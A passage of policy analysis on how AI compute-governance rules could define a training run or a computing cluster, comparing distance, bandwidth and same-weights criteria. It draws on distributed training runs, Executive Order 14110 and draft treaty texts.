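| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time | 5.5% of the time spent exchanging updates |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 over 40 days | Loss close to that of a comparable run at one site |

Exchanging updates takes time, and a model may also learn less from each operation when its copies drift apart between exchanges. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but it did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differed in their training text and methods, so the scores can't isolate the effect of using many sites. Matching Llama 2 shows that the method works, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the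 result doesn't show that the method can produce a model as good as the best of 2026.

Internet runs are still far smaller than the largest runs in data centres. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models, but did not expect them to catch up this decade. It saw gathering enough chips as the main obstacle.

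Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because much of the work is the model attempting tasks, and separate machines can make those attempts with little communication. In a run called INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. A distance limit drawn around the machines that updated the weights could therefore have left out up to four-fifths of the run's compute.

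### Definitions based on place or connection

The revoked Executive Order 14110 defined a computing cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips have that capacity.

The word "transitively" means that machines can be linked in a chain, as explosions can under the PNE Treaty. If a fast link joins machine A to machine B and another joins B to C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C have no direct link. But the order measured links by speed instead of length. It also required the whole chain to fit inside one data centre, while the treaty doesn't limit how far its chain can extend.

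The outer limit could split machines that worked closely together into separate clusters. Two data centres with 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second each, joined by WEKA's link, would have counted as two clusters, each below the threshold, even though the link is 1,360 times faster than the order required. The definition also did not specify whether several buildings on one campus counted as a single data centre.

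The order used this definition mainly to find hardware. Owners had to report that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have made those reports quarterly. The separate duty to report on a large model did not depend on where the training took place.

One part of the order, however, did use location to determine which models counted. It told the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud companies report certain training by foreign customers. Until the department set its own criteria, the reports would cover any model that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster of the kind just described. It is unclear whether these criteria covered a model trained on three such clusters in different cities.

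The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also caps training compute, covers groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. That threshold is less than 1/6,000 of the order's. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the threshold equals roughly 50 to 160 consumer computers. It is meant to exclude most household and personal use.

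A related draft gives a fuller definition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, presents itself as an illustrative example by people who are not experts in international law. Its definitions are in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, which treats chips as a "networked cluster" if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
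- The connections between their machines have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

Because chips only have to meet one condition, this definition groups far more of them into clusters than the order's definition did. Three servers in the same building with eight H100s each are a covered cluster even if nothing connects them. Chips on different continents are also a cluster if they work on the same job.

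The last condition matters for internet training. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B probably had far less than the computing power of 16 H100s at home, and their connections were slow, but they were training one model together. The condition makes less difference for Covenant-72B, because each participant's eight B200s had about the computing power of 18 H100s and would have been over the limit alone.

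A covered cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" would include unconnected chips in different countries. The drafters almost certainly did not mean that, because the three conditions would then have no purpose.

Under the draft treaty, whether hardware is covered depends on where it is and how it is connected. The treaty's separate definition of a training run includes neither distance nor bandwidth.

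### A 40 km limit in two cases

Suppose a law caps a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts all training within 40 km as one run. A developer trains one model at three data centres, each 1,000 km from the others. Each site contributes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the sites exchange updates throughout. The law would count three runs, each well under the cap, even though training the model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, a fifth more than the cap allows.

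A chain of 40 km links would join these sites only if at least 24 other training sites lay between each pair. Raising the limit to 1,000 km would join them, but it would also join many unrelated data centres.

Suppose two companies rent chips in the same building. Each trains its own model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two models share no weights or data. The law would treat the two as a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and forbid it, although each company used only 60% of the cap.

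| Rule for joining training | One model at three sites | Two companies' models in one building |
|---|---|---|
| Within 40 km | Wrong: three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Wrong: one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| On machines joined by fast links | Right only if fast links join the sites | Wrong if the companies' machines share a fast network |
| On the same weights | Right: one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Right: two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

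Bandwidth would be a better measure than distance, since it has more effect on whether sites can train together. But a fast connection shows only that machines could work on the same model, not that they did. For example, a cloud company may connect all the chips in a building to one fast network and rent them to dozens of customers.

The law could count only training by the same developer. That would separate the two companies' training, but it would still treat two unrelated models as one run if one developer trained them in the same building. It would also still split the training of the model at three sites into separate runs.

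Counting nearby explosions as one test makes more sense than counting nearby training as one run. Distant seismometers often can't tell the explosions apart, and the same country fires both devices, so it can keep their total under the limit. Two companies training in one data centre may not know about each other, so neither could ensure that their combined training stayed under the cap.

### Using location to find facilities

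Location is much more useful for finding the chips than for defining a training run. Kryś and colleagues say the largest training runs in 2025 needed well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. A building that draws that much power is hard to hide. Epoch AI considers computing power easy to track when it is in a few huge data centres, or in many large ones joined by dedicated fibre.

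If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* would go further and have each country move its covered chips into declared facilities, overseen by international inspectors. According to the commentary, governments could probably locate large data centres within days or weeks, but moving the chips could take longer because countries might have to build more space for them. Because a country could keep some chips secret, the draft also relies on intelligence gathering and inspections at suspected sites.

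Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still need records of what each facility trained. In the example with three sites, each facility would report 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and identify the model. Inspectors could add the three amounts for that model, just as they would add training that resumed after a pause. The records from the shared building would list two models, and inspectors would keep their totals separate.

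This works best when one organisation coordinates the training, because it can report on all its sites, however far apart they are. Kryś and colleagues call such training "distributed" if it uses several distant sites, and "decentralised" if a community provides the chips and nobody is in charge. In a fully decentralised run, there might be nobody to ask for a complete record, though no system had reached that point by mid-2025.

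Home computers are also too small and numerous to inspect like data centres. Epoch AI concludes that rules enforced through large data centres may not reach models small enough to train over the internet. So far, those models have used far less training compute than the thresholds in current laws. Covenant-72B, for example, used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.
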